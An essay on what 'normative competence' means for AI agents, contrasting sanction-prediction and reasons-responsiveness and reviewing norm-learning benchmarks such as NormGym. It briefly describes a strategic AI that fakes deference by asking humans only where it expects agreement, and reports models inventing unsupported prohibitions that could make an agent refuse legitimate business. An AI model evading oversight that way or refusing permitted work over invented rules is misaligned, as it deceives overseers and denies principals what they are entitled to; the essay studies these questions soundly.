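O'Keefe and colleagues propose *law-following AI*, agents that serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them. Legislators would impose legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them any rights, and would require developers to design agents that meet those duties. The proposal mainly covers high-stakes uses, especially in government, and central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure when private users should be required to use law-following agents, and they would consider letting an agent take some legal risks. The idea has since attracted a research community. More than forty scholars met to discuss it in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), though the proceedings do not report a consensus.

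Hadfield and her co-authors group law-following AI with approaches that treat democratic values as static parameters, which isn't quite fair. O'Keefe and colleagues reject the older idea of translating a few laws into computer code, and note that current models can already read laws in ordinary language with some reliability. A future agent could therefore look up the relevant law when needed, keep track of amendments, and consult a lawyer in a hard case.

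O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law of a republic, though morally imperfect, is also a more legitimate constraint than values that developers choose themselves. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, after Google had tried to make its images of people more diverse. Many people took this as a sign that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. Law's legitimacy is a real advantage over social competence, because an agent that tries to read a community's unwritten norms may apply its developer's opinions instead.

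A law-following agent would do quite well in the supplier cases. It would turn down the false report, and would probably refuse the payment to its own wallet as a bribe. It would recognise the small-claims judgment as binding. But the law probably wouldn't settle whether it should keep buying from a supplier whom people on social media accuse of tax evasion, or how it should answer the official.

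Scale makes this gap more serious. A single buyer is free to drop the supplier over a rumour. But if ten thousand agents read the same post and drop the supplier on the same afternoon, they may bankrupt it without a hearing. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues more generally that conduct that is harmless in humans can be harmful at the speed and scale of AI systems, and that lawmakers did not write existing laws with billions of agents in mind. It adds that legal concepts such as intent are hard to apply to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues expect legislatures to pass new laws, but these will have gaps as well.

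If law-following agents would prevent the worst harms, though, the argument would support only the weaker conclusion that agents need social competence for conduct that is lawful but could still do damage in combination. Nobody has measured how much a democracy's health depends on such conduct.

### Agents that stop and ask

The other proposal is for the agent to refer doubtful cases to a human. Incomplete-contract theory is compatible with this, since contracting parties often leave a gap for a judge to fill later. But as with the official's email, the agent first has to recognise which cases are doubtful.

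Suppose the purchasing agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, five of which need a human. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. If the agent refers only 20, one person can review them in 100 minutes. But if it chose those 20 at random, they would include a decision that needs a human only once every ten days, on average.

A crude list would help a lot. The retailer could tell the agent to refer a message to a human if it comes from a public official, includes a court document, accuses someone of a crime or offers the agent itself payment. This would catch every supplier case described so far. The list would be less useful once people learned what was on it, because the official could have a friend write instead, and the supplier could describe the false report as "help with a competitor". It would also send a human every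 routine email from a licensing office.

The human may also be the problem. A manager who would like to see the competitor in trouble might approve the false report.

An agent's willingness to ask is not good evidence that it can be trusted either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether it could be evidence for a strategic AI system with its own goals, since a human's intervention hinders those goals more the further they are from the human's. But the system could ask often about matters on which it expects the human to agree, and act on the rest without asking.

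Even so, the option of asking weakens the conclusion considerably. An agent that does not know whether the retailer should drop a supplier after one conviction can ask. It only has to recognise that a norm may be at stake and find someone with the authority to decide. This still takes normative competence, but much less than resolving the case would.

### Does judgement mean predicting punishment?

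Premises 1 to 3 give good reason to think that an agent with real discretion needs judgement, but they do not show that this judgement must consist in predicting sanctions, which is central to how Hadfield and her co-authors define competence.

The same question arises for law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues ask what an agent should do when the law is unclear. If it relies on its own reading, it may reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide, because this ties it to a human authority. But the agent might correctly predict that its principal will win because someone has bribed the judge or hidden the evidence, and that would not make the conduct legal. Some rules that bind the executive are also unlikely ever to reach a court, so there may be no ruling to predict.

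O'Keefe and colleagues suggest restricting what the prediction may take into account. US federal courts already work under such a restriction when they predict how a state's highest court would interpret state law. If the swing judge took bribes, it would be improper for them to base the prediction on that. But an agent must already have some idea of what makes a ruling proper to leave bribery out, and it can't get that idea just by predicting rulings.

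The example of the mover and the vase raises the same difficulty for unwritten norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the mover's common sense as a sense of "what actions society will sanction", and write that she avoids the vase only if she concludes that the community would punish her for breaking it. Yet most people would walk around a vase even in an empty house, because they can see that it belongs to somebody who would miss it.

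Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people also feel guilt, and propose a machine equivalent. The system would count a loss whenever it predicts that a community would judge its action wrongful. Like Smith's impartial spectator, it would reject the false report even if nobody could trace it. But the system would then be predicting what people would think rather than what they will do, and people usually have reasons for thinking an action wrong. An agent that understood those reasons might better handle a case the community has never discussed.

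The best defence of premise 4 is that communities differ, and reasoning alone won't tell an agent which one it is in. Hadfield and her co-authors imagine a new supplier whose salesperson makes negative remarks in emails about a racial group or a political party. In one democracy, people might expect a business to avoid the supplier over the racial remarks but ignore the political ones. People in another might value free speech so highly that they think neither should affect a purchase, while those in a third might expect businesses to shun anyone who is abusive. All three could be reasonable democracies. An agent that worked out its own answer and applied it everywhere would override a choice that belongs to the people of each democracy.

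To find out what a community has chosen, the agent has to look at what its members say and do, including what they punish. Premise 4 seems right to that extent, but this makes sanctions only part of the evidence for what the community accepts. If customers boycott a supplier over unpaid taxes, the agent can learn that the town cares about tax evasion, but it would still have to find out whether the supplier had paid.

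## Normative competence as recognising and acting on reasons

Philosophers have long used the ability to respond to reasons to explain why people hold adults responsible for what they do, but not toddlers or dogs. Williams (2017) points out in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment* that the vocabulary of responsibility hints at this explanation, since a responsible person can respond to a challenge, give an account of an action, or answer for it. A dog may snap at someone who kicks it, but it can't explain what was wrong with the kick or consider an excuse.

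### Sanctions, reasons and a dictator's son

Some twentieth-century philosophers tried to explain responsibility through sanctions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is only asking whom it would be effective to punish or reward. J. J. C. Smart defended a similar theory in 1961. On this theory, a responsible agent is one whose behaviour can be shaped by incentives, which is close to what Hadfield and her co-authors mean by a normatively competent agent.

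R. Jay Wallace objected that this leaves out the attitude involved in blame. People blame a particular person for something they did, whereas an incentive may work on anyone who hears about it. If only the influence mattered, a court could have grounds to punish someone it knew to be innocent, as long as this frightened enough others into behaving well.

The philosopher Susan Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, imagines JoJo, the son of a cruel dictator, who grows up sharing his father's values. JoJo does what he wants and, on reflection, approves of wanting it. Wolf argues that he is still not responsible, because he is not sane. By sanity she means the ability to know right from wrong.

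JoJo could be excellent at predicting which actions will be punished. He might know which joke would anger his father and which officer he can safely humiliate. But he can't see that a prisoner's pain is a reason not to torture him.

Wolf's conclusion about blame is controversial. She thought most people would share her intuition about JoJo, but according to *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010), the experimental data do not seem to support this. Williams adds that if a lack of moral ability excuses people, the people whom others most need to hold responsible will be the least responsible. It is also hard to tell who lacks the ability, since a man brought up as a racist might still respond to an argument from fairness. But these are objections to excusing JoJo, and someone who blames him can still agree that he is missing something important.

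In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), Wallace describes what is missing as both the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to control one's behaviour in the light of them. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza similarly distinguish being *receptive* to reasons (recognising them) from being *reactive* to them (acting on them).

Fischer and Ravizza require an agent's receptivity to follow an understandable pattern. Suppose a purchasing agent would drop a supplier whose food poisoned ten people, but sees no reason to drop one whose food poisoned a hundred. It gets the first case right, but it has not understood why poisoning matters. Fischer and Ravizza require much less of reactivity. The agent need only act on a good reason to do otherwise in some possible situation.

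That standard makes sense for blame, because a weak-willed person who sees a good reason and ignores it is still at fault. But it is far too low for deciding whether to trust an AI agent. A retailer would not want a purchasing agent that always recognises political retaliation but still takes part in it 999 times out of 1,000.

### Lazar's version for AI systems

Lazar adapts this tradition when he defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. He focuses mainly on reasons for action, especially moral ones, because they tend to matter most. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say they make no claim about whether language models can be guilty of anything.

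*Analytical competence* is the ability to recognise and understand reasons and to know which actions they support. *Practical competence* is the disposition to act accordingly. Someone can have either without the other. A corrupt judge may understand why bribery is wrong. A man who can save only one of two drowning people, his wife or a stranger, does not need to work out a justification before he saves his wife. Lazar concedes that doing a PhD in moral philosophy does not obviously make people behave better, so his lab's focus on analytical competence might not lead to better behaviour.

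He also distinguishes *local* competence, which concerns a single case, from *global* competence, which concerns how an agent's judgments in many cases fit together. His research group, the MINT Lab, divides reasoning about a single case into steps. In the case of the official's message about the supplier, the agent has to notice that the supplier opposed the official's re-election, which the message doesn't mention. It has to connect this fact with a reason, namely that people should be able to oppose officials without losing their livelihoods. It then has to weigh that reason against others, such as the risk of offending the official, and reach a sensible conclusion.

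Global competence has three parts. *Consistency* means giving the same answer to the same message each time. *Robustness* means the answer does not change with irrelevant details, such as the official's party or how politely he writes. *Coherence* concerns messages that differ in ways that matter. If the agent resists the official when a small contract is at stake but gives way over a slightly larger one, it should be able to say why the size matters. If it can't, it should revise one of its judgments. Lazar takes this idea of mutual adjustment from the political philosopher John Rawls, who called the result *reflective equilibrium*.

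Language models choose their words partly at random, so one model might advise keeping the supplier in 70 of 100 runs and dropping it in the other 30. Lazar asks whether this inconsistency makes the model incompetent, or whether the majority answer over many runs is its real answer. If a retailer's software runs the model only once per message, about three in ten officials who want the supplier dropped will succeed.

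Lazar considers coherence the most important of the three. A model can easily invent a justification for either side of a dispute, but it is harder to invent a hundred that fit together. A coherent agent is therefore more predictable in situations unlike those in its training. But a coherent agent isn't necessarily good. JoJo may apply his father's values with perfect coherence, so Lazar also needs a standard for the conclusions themselves.

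### Why the standard is reasonableness

The obvious standard is truth, and most researchers have used some version of it. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared models' moral judgments with a reference answer, often supplied by paid online workers. In the 2024 talk *Evaluating the Ethical Competence of LLMs*, Lazar rejects the idea that ethical competence is a matter of agreeing with such workers.

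One problem is that a crowd may not have a usable collective opinion. Snoswell and colleagues cite Christian List and Philip Pettit's work on how majority opinions can contradict one another. Suppose three people consider the official's message, and all agree that the retailer should ignore it if, and only if, two claims are true: the message is political retaliation, and retailers ought to resist retaliation.

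| | Is this retaliation? | Should retailers resist retaliation? | Should the retailer ignore the message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each person's views are consistent, an agent that learned to match the majority on every question would hold inconsistent beliefs: that this was retaliation, that retailers should resist retaliation, and that this retailer should not resist.

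The deeper problem is that thoughtful people disagree about many moral questions even when they know the facts. Rawls thought free societies would always produce such disagreement. Lazar's lab therefore asks whether an answer is *reasonable*, meaning that it falls within a socially acceptable range and rests on good reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues expect a reasonable agent to reach acceptable verdicts, justify them adequately, treat morally similar cases alike, and make only reasonable mistakes. Paying a supplier who sends a skilfully forged court order would be a reasonable mistake. The retailer can foresee it and require the agent to check orders with the court, but could hardly prepare for an agent that mistook a birthday card for a court order.

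This is a looser notion than Rawls's own, as Snoswell and colleagues acknowledge. Rawls asked how citizens with different religions and moral views could share a government on fair terms. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he credits citizens with two *moral powers*. The first is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, or a view of what makes a life worth living. Reasonable citizens offer one another fair terms, keep to them if others do, and accept that people can disagree with them without being stupid or wicked.

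A purchasing agent needs something like the first power but not the second, since nobody wants it to buy goods according to its own idea of a worthwhile life. Whether an AI system could have both matters for its status. *On AI Personhood Without Sentience*, a paper that Lazar has presented, argues that even an AI agent with no capacity for feeling could satisfy Rawls's political conception of the person.

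Rawls also proposed a duty of *public reason*. When officials or citizens decide fundamental political questions, they should justify their decisions in terms that other citizens, as free and equal, could accept whatever their religion. If a city's AI agent denied an unmarried couple a basic right because scripture condemns their relationship, it would violate this duty even if the scripture were true. A shopkeeper who prefers suppliers of her own faith usually wouldn't violate it, because she isn't deciding anything on behalf of the public. A model that worked for both the city and the shopkeeper would have to use different kinds of reasons in each job.

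Lazar would extend public reason to very powerful AI systems in general, but he worries that his own standard of reasonableness is too permissive for them. He argues that a strict libertarian who thinks people owe one another nothing beyond non-interference has a reasonable but unpleasant view. One neighbour like that does little harm, but a superintelligent system with the same outlook might do a great deal. But he thinks that training such a system on a single demanding conception of moral truth should terrify anyone who rejects that conception. So he prefers to treat a system with the power of a state as liberals treat the state, by constraining it and requiring justifications that the people under it cannot reasonably reject.

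Someone who believes that moral questions have true answers could accept all this, just as someone can be sure that a religion is false and still think the government should not suppress it. But the phrase "socially acceptable range" is a weak point, because societies have accepted terrible things.

### No invoices on Thursdays

Suppose it is rude in a certain town to send an invoice on a Thursday, though nobody remembers why. Clients who receive an invoice that day pay late and complain to their friends. An AI agent has just started sending invoices for a plumber there.

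The agent has to learn this rule from the clients' behaviour or from somebody who knows it, because no amount of moral reasoning would reveal it. Suppose the agent initially puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 against a norm about Thursdays. If clients pay 60% of Thursday invoices late where there is such a norm, and only 10% where there isn't, each late payment multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by six. After four late payments in a row, the odds are about 1.3 to 1 in favour, and after five they are nearly 8 to 1.

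The social sense of competence clearly does better here. Lazar does not deny that such knowledge matters, and says that social norms sometimes matter more than morality. Once the agent knows the rule, the reasons sense can explain why it should normally comply, because following the rule barely inconveniences the plumber and breaking it offends people. It can also explain why the agent should make an exception and send an invoice on Thursday if a client needs it that day to meet an insurance deadline.

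### A town that punishes fairness

Suppose a restaurant uses an AI agent to take bookings, and the town boycotts any restaurant that serves members of a particular minority. In a month, 100 of them try to book. Serving them would earn the restaurant 1,000, and the boycott would cost it 5,000.

An agent that predicts sanctions well and protects its employer's income will turn away every minority customer. Turning them away also scores better on the formal measure of compliance. Since the town classifies serving the minority as impermissible, an agent commits 100 violations if it accepts all 100 bookings and none if it refuses them.

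An agent competent in the reasons sense sees that the customers' ancestry has no bearing on whether they should get a table. It would still be reckless to ignore the town's hostility, because a mob might attack the diners. The agent should warn the restaurant's owner, and perhaps the customers. But it would treat the hostility as a danger to plan for, whereas the agent that only reads sanctions would treat it as guidance about what is permissible.

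Hadfield and her co-authors have a partial answer, because a town is rarely the highest authority. National law may forbid restaurants from refusing customers because of their race, as US law has since 1964. An agent that looks to the overarching classification institution would then accept the bookings. But this works only if the country has a good law. A few years before 1964, many laws in the American South required segregation.

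The case is also awkward for Lazar. If a reasonable verdict is one within the range this town accepts, then serving the minority isn't reasonable, however good the argument for it. He can avoid that result by relying more on Rawls, who limits the reasonable to terms people could offer one another as free and equal. The minority could not accept exclusion on those terms. But Rawls's standard is a moral one, and nobody can derive it from a survey of what the town finds acceptable.

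### Rosa Parks and the bus driver

In 1955, a bus driver in Montgomery, Alabama, told Rosa Parks that he would have her arrested if she did not give up her seat to a white passenger. She told him he could do that and stayed seated.

Parks detected the sanction and knew exactly which behaviour would cause it, but she did not adjust. She therefore falls short of the definition of social competence, read literally. The formal version can accommodate her by including in her reward the value she placed on resisting segregation, so that she was doing as well as she could by her own values. But the same change would also accommodate a segregationist who later blocked the door of an integrated school and waited for the police. Both expected punishment and thought it worth bearing. Distinguishing them requires asking whether the law each opposed was unjust.

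The reasons sense gives the better answer about Parks, but she and her allies also needed social competence. Black residents of Montgomery boycotted the buses for more than a year, and the organisers had to judge whether enough people would take part. The boycott was large-scale third-party punishment, since most of the boycotters had not been on the bus with Parks.

This does not mean that AI agents should break laws they consider unjust. An agent's reasoning might be wrong, and thousands of copies could act on the same mistake. A developer could build an agent that understands why Rosa Parks was right to break the law but leaves civil disobedience to people.

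### Would the same agent serve a tyrant?

The restaurant case leads to a more general objection to the social sense. Suppose people in two countries punish the same conduct with the same probability. In one country, citizens chose the rules and can change them, while in the other, a dictator imposed the rules and people punish violators out of fear. Agents that only predict sanctions will behave identically in both countries, so like the Hadfield-Weingast model they are based on, they cannot distinguish just orders from unjust ones.

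AI agents that read an official's power accurately and never hesitate might even make a tyrant's job easier, because they would remove an obstacle he faces today. An official who wants to ruin an opponent now has to rely on dozens of managers, some of whom will refuse out of decency or stubbornness, and some of whom will not get round to it.

The danger is greatest while a democracy is decaying. Suppose the official begins to delay building permits for firms that trade with his critics. The law has not changed, and many managers would take months to notice the pattern. A socially competent agent is supposed to predict where norms are heading, so it may stop trading with the critics within a week. Other agents will see this, expect more firms to do the same, and may follow, so their accurate predictions would help bring about the order they predict.

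Hadfield and her co-authors can reply that the agent should satisfy Smith's impartial spectator as well as avoid punishment. But their formal spectator applies the community's own standards, so in a tyranny it would condemn disloyalty to the tyrant. A spectator could instead condemn the tyrant by judging what really deserves blame, but it would have to use moral reasons to do so.

They also write, in passing, of avoiding "fair" punishment and taking part only in fair punishment. A procedural account of fairness, based on qualities such as clarity, generality and neutral judgment, would rule out a lot of actual tyranny, because dictators tend to punish on a whim. But it would allow a clear, stable and impartially applied law that banned all criticism of the government. To call the punishment of critics under that law unfair, one has to say what is wrong with the law itself.

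A better reply appeals to popular control of the classification institution. The agent could look for evidence that voters can remove the people who make the rules, or that courts sometimes rule against the government. These are partly matters of fact that the agent could check without a theory of justice. It would then have grounds to distrust the dictator's rules even if everyone obeyed them. But a majority can control its institutions and still persecute a minority, which is why Hadfield and her co-authors also require a democratic order to reflect the equal worth and dignity of all. An agent can't use a count of sanctions to determine whether an institution does this.

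Their agents would also be able to recognise when someone deliberately breaks a norm to contest it. They could then recognise what someone like Parks is doing, but they still couldn't distinguish her from the segregationist. Perhaps an agent doesn't need to make that distinction, and could instead explain the likely consequences to the person it works for and let that person decide whether the norm is worth contesting.

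The strongest defence of the social sense is to leave the moral judgment to humans. People could decide which countries are democratic enough, deploy socially competent agents only there, and switch them off if things go badly wrong. But democracies usually decay gradually, and the people with the power to switch the agents off may benefit from the decay. For the agents to resist in such a case, at least some of them must recognise the reasons for resisting.

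### What reasoning alone would miss

Defenders of the social sense can reply with the reverse objection, that an AI system which only reasons from principles may reason well and still ignore what a community has decided for itself. Smith was arguing against philosophers who treated morality as a matter of pure reason, much like mathematics, and Hadfield and her co-authors have a similar complaint about such AI systems.

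Suppose a town runs short of water and has to ration it, either equally per household or equally per person. After a long public meeting, the residents vote for 300 litres a day per household. A family of six gets 50 litres each, and a widow who lives alone gets all 300. An AI agent that manages the supply might conclude, with good arguments, that rationing per person would be fairer. But if it changed the rations, it would take the decision away from the people who had the right to make it. They may also have had reasons it never considered, such as not wanting the council to count who sleeps in each house.

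A defender of the reasons sense can answer that the vote is itself a weighty reason, so an agent that disregards it is reasoning badly. Snoswell and colleagues would also want the agent to be *steerable*, meaning that the community it serves can adjust the agent's moral outlook within reasonable limits. This answer is sound in principle, and it means a full account of responding to reasons has to include much of what Hadfield and her co-authors describe, because the agent must be able to find out what the town decided, including decisions nobody wrote down.

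It is less clear that training would give the town's decision the right weight. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* argues that conforming to norms is not enough to make an agent responsible, and that a responsible agent can recognise its own errors. A clever agent may instead decide that the town's vote was the error. The developer would have to train it to carry out many decisions it considers mistaken, but to refuse if the town voted to give a minority no water at all.

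Between those extremes, people will disagree about where the agent should stop deferring. Suppose the town voted to give newcomers half as much water as everyone else. Some would call that an unwise rule that the town is entitled to make, and others would call it persecution.

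## Can AI agents learn a community's unwritten rules?

An agent has to find out what a town has decided before it can defer to those decisions, and the town may never have written them down. It is hard to test whether language models can do this. If a robot lowers its voice in a library, it may have noticed how readers react to noise, or it may be repeating what it learned about libraries from its training text. Only the ability to learn from people's reactions would help it in a town whose customs nobody has written about.

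### Why experimenters use silly rules

Experimenters avoid this problem by inventing *silly rules*, the literature's name for enforced norms with arbitrary content and no direct effect on anyone's welfare. The ban on Thursday invoices is one example. Moral reasoning couldn't reveal such a rule, and a model can't have read about one that an experimenter has just made up. If the model reliably follows the rule, it must have learned it from the community.

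Societies have many silly rules, such as those about what to wear on one's head or how far to stand from a stranger. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) presents a formal model in which groups with more silly rules do better, as long as the rules impose no burden. One explanation is that serious crimes are rare, so people seldom find out whether their neighbours would punish one. But in a village with strict rules about hats, they can see every day whether anybody still enforces the rules.

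Simple artificial learners benefit from silly rules too. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020), agents foraged for berries, some of which were poisonous but caused harm only later. The delay made it hard for an agent to tell which berry was responsible, so it helped when other agents punished anyone who ate the poisonous kind. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry made the agents learn faster and more reliably to punish violations and obey the taboos, presumably because it gave them more practice. The 2022 simulation in which agents learned to punish before they learned to comply was a later version of this experiment.

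Those agents learned by trial and error during training, but a purchasing agent that arrives in a new town has to learn the town's rules at inference time, from whatever it happens to see there.

### A café with a hidden rule

Li and colleagues built NormGym to test this kind of learning. In each episode, a language model controls a newcomer to a café drawn on a grid, and simple programs control the five to nine other customers. The newcomer has to order at the counter or take a seat, and then leave. It earns 10 points for each of the two goals, and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for bumping into somebody and 20 for breaking the café's hidden norm. A single violation cancels everything the newcomer can earn, so it has no reason to break a norm it knows. The test therefore measures competence, and doesn't show whether a model would comply when nobody was watching.

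The 50 hidden norms fall into four families. *Access* norms restrict where people may go. For example, they might forbid leaving through the left-hand door. *Procedure* norms govern how or when people move, and might forbid movement on every third turn. *Coordination* norms set the shape of the queue, such as a zigzag away from the counter. *Allocation* norms determine who gets what, and might reserve one group of seats for customers in orange shirts.

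Whenever somebody breaks the norm, a red cross marks them for one step. At least one customer ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see what happens to others who break it. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and writes down its best guess after each one. It then uses its final guess in six test episodes per norm, 300 in total, half in the café and half in another place such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues designed the tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. To succeed, the newcomer must reach both goals without breaking it.

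| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, the best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Best human performance on each norm (25 norms) | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Claude Opus 5 reached about 96% of its goals, so most of its failures came from breaking the norm. The small drop outside the café suggests that the models mostly learned rules they could apply elsewhere, rather than a safe route around one room.

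Scores vary a lot between families of norms. In the café, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of episodes with queueing norms but only 30% of those with allocation norms, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did better with allocation norms (48%) than with queueing norms (21%). Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every episode with a procedure norm. Each figure comes from fewer than 50 episodes, but one would not expect such differences from the general ability that Hadfield and her co-authors describe.

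The models were also told to look for a social norm and what the red cross meant, which is more help than a stranger usually gets. A shop in the flooded town would first have to work out whether its customers were punishing it.

The human score may overstate how well a typical participant did. Hadfield claims that anyone dropped into any human community, at any point in history, could figure out its norms, but Li and colleagues did not set out to test that. They wanted to check that the tasks were solvable, so they had 50 people try two of the 25 norms each and reported only the best of the roughly four attempts at each norm. If each person had a 40% chance of mastering a norm and otherwise failed completely, the best of four would succeed 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of the time. The typical participant may therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5, which had only one attempt at learning each norm.

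For comparison, Li and colleagues trained an older kind of system by trial and error, for a million steps on each norm. At best, it succeeded in 12.7% of the café episodes. It spent more than half of its steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the episodes it did nothing else. Without the penalties for violations and collisions, it reached nearly all its goals but broke the norm almost every time. It had mainly learned from the penalties to keep still, which is safe in a café, but a purchasing agent that learned to do the same would be useless.

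### Learning from one's own punishment

Because the newcomers wrote down their guesses, Li and colleagues could see which evidence changed those guesses. The guesses improved most after the newcomer itself broke the norm, less after somebody else broke it, and hardly at all after other customers did something without being punished. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own experience.

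In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that customers must not move when they were within six squares of someone from another group. It then saw other customers make 173 such moves without receiving a red cross. Since the café punishes every violation, one of those moves should have been enough to refute the guess. Even if the café punished only one violation in ten, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would be about 1 in 80 million. The model gave up the guess only when it received a red cross itself.

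An agent like this has to offend people to learn. It might have to drop a supplier for a bad reason, and lose customers over it, before learning that the town objects, even if the shop next door had already made the same mistake in public. People can probably learn from other people's mistakes. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* explores whether people who watch others punish can extract a general rule about enforcement and apply it to new kinds of violation, though it describes the mechanisms of such learning as unknown.

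NormGym's design may exaggerate the models' weakness here. The newcomer gets a written record of its ten most recent steps, plus up to five earlier steps on which it broke the norm. A violation by another customer appears only as a red cross in that step's picture. Unless the model mentions the cross in its reasoning, that information is lost by the next step. A fairer test would record everybody's sanctions in the same way. But the record does list where the other customers were, so the design is a less convincing explanation of why the models learned so little from unpunished behaviour.

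The models also settled on their guesses too early. The stronger ones improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, even though they kept breaking the norm and receiving red crosses.

Many guesses contained rules that did not exist. When Li and colleagues split Claude Opus 5's final guesses into separate rules, 43% of those rules were unsupported additions. In one case, the model correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. An invented prohibition does little harm in a café with plenty of other routes, but a purchasing agent that invented one might refuse to deal with a supplier nobody in the town objects to.

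Li and colleagues tried to train the missing ability into a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, using 33 of the norms and keeping 17 for the test. In one exercise, the model learned to judge whether another customer's move broke the norm, and its accuracy on unfamiliar norms rose from 53%, little better than guessing, to 80%. But after this exercise alone, it completed no café episode without a violation. Adding practice in choosing permissible moves gave the best result, seven successful episodes out of 51 (13.7%). Even then, the model hardly revised its guesses after seeing others break the norm.

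That result gives little hope that a little extra training will fix the problem, but it comes from a model with only about four billion parameters. A large developer might get much better results with a stronger model.

### Copying the rule and everything else

A red cross is an unusually clear sanction. People more often respond to a broken norm by going quiet, and *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can learn from that. Three language models discuss a series of 50 hard exam questions. Two of them, both GPT-5-nano, are established members that follow a hidden norm. The third, the much weaker Gemma-3 4B, is a newcomer. If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the others share their reasoning with it, which helps it get the answer right. Otherwise they reply "No response."

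The 48 norms include adding a smiley, ending with "(end)", staying under 30 words, and writing the invented word "drendal" instead of "and". The newcomer mostly watches the first discussions and takes part more as the series goes on.

With nothing but a memory of its last ten discussions, the newcomer largely failed to follow the norms, and replacing it with a version of Claude Sonnet did not solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues then added *normative modules*, components in which a second model edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

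- The simplest shows the second model some past discussions and tells it to make the message consistent with them.
- Another has it state the rule in words first, and then apply it.
- A contrastive version also compares messages that received answers with messages that met silence.
- The most elaborate one tries to infer what each established member believes the norm to be.

All of this helped, but unevenly. The simplest module did best, and its messages followed the norm 61% of the time on average. Stating the rule first worked slightly better when the second model was Gemma 4 31B, but brought the rate to only 12% with GPT-5-nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B.

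Norms that required one small insertion, such as a symbol, were the easiest for agents to follow. When a norm required using a word an exact number of times, agents succeeded only 17% of the time, though some of these failures may reflect trouble with counting rather than with discovering the rule. More surprisingly, one combination of model and module followed the norm of opening with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but the norm of opening with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time. An agent that had grasped the idea of a required opening word should do about equally well with either word.

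In 2025, Hadfield called it an open question whether models need special machinery for noticing punishment or could work out a new norm without it. Wynn and colleagues conclude that some such machinery is necessary. But the newcomer with only a memory was also at a disadvantage because its instructions never mentioned a norm and only encouraged it to restart the discussion if the others became unwilling to talk. Most of the modules' instructions say that the group has a norm or hidden criteria, and some add that the rule might concern a required word or symbol. Perhaps a strong model would have needed only a sentence like that. In NormGym, the models had such a sentence and no extra module, and the best of them learned about half the norms well enough to succeed.

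In one experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave the established members personal habits unrelated to the norm. The norm in one group was to include a lightning-bolt symbol, but members also used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The most elaborate module treated all four as required in every response. In general, combinations of model and module that followed the norm better also copied more of the habits. The modules that tracked sanctions still copied habits, but somewhat less.

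A cautious newcomer could sensibly copy everything, because adding a star has no downside and leaving it out might mean silence. Wynn and colleagues cite research finding that children also copy pointless actions when they suspect a social rule, although preschoolers do it less when copying has a downside. To create such a downside, they limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply with nearly every module, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model.

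Wynn and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the models kept copying until they had no room left for the norm or the answer. That is plausible, but a small symbol is also harder to spot among fourteen lines of verse.

Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result from GPT-5.6 Sol. They took eight norms on which it had a perfect score and gave all the other customers an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the whole norm. It did worse on the other two, both about forbidden doors, in one case because it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way. But GPT-5.6 Sol is far stronger than the models in the debate experiment, it had red crosses to go by rather than silence, and it was tested on norms it already found easy. So it is unclear whether indiscriminate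 copying is a lasting weakness of language models or mainly a weakness of small ones.

Suppose three shops in a town stop buying from the same supplier, one because of late deliveries and two because they have closed their garden departments. The supplier also opposed the official's re-election. If the purchasing agent treats whatever its neighbours do as a norm, it might mistake these separate decisions for a boycott and join in. The next agent would then see four shops avoiding the supplier.

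### Norms that people have written about

Hadfield co-authored both NormGym and *Reading the Room*, which follow her theory in treating a norm as whatever the group sanctions. Independent researchers in Sweden asked a different question, and the models did much better.

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 cases, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 cases from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked language models to estimate the average rating for each case.

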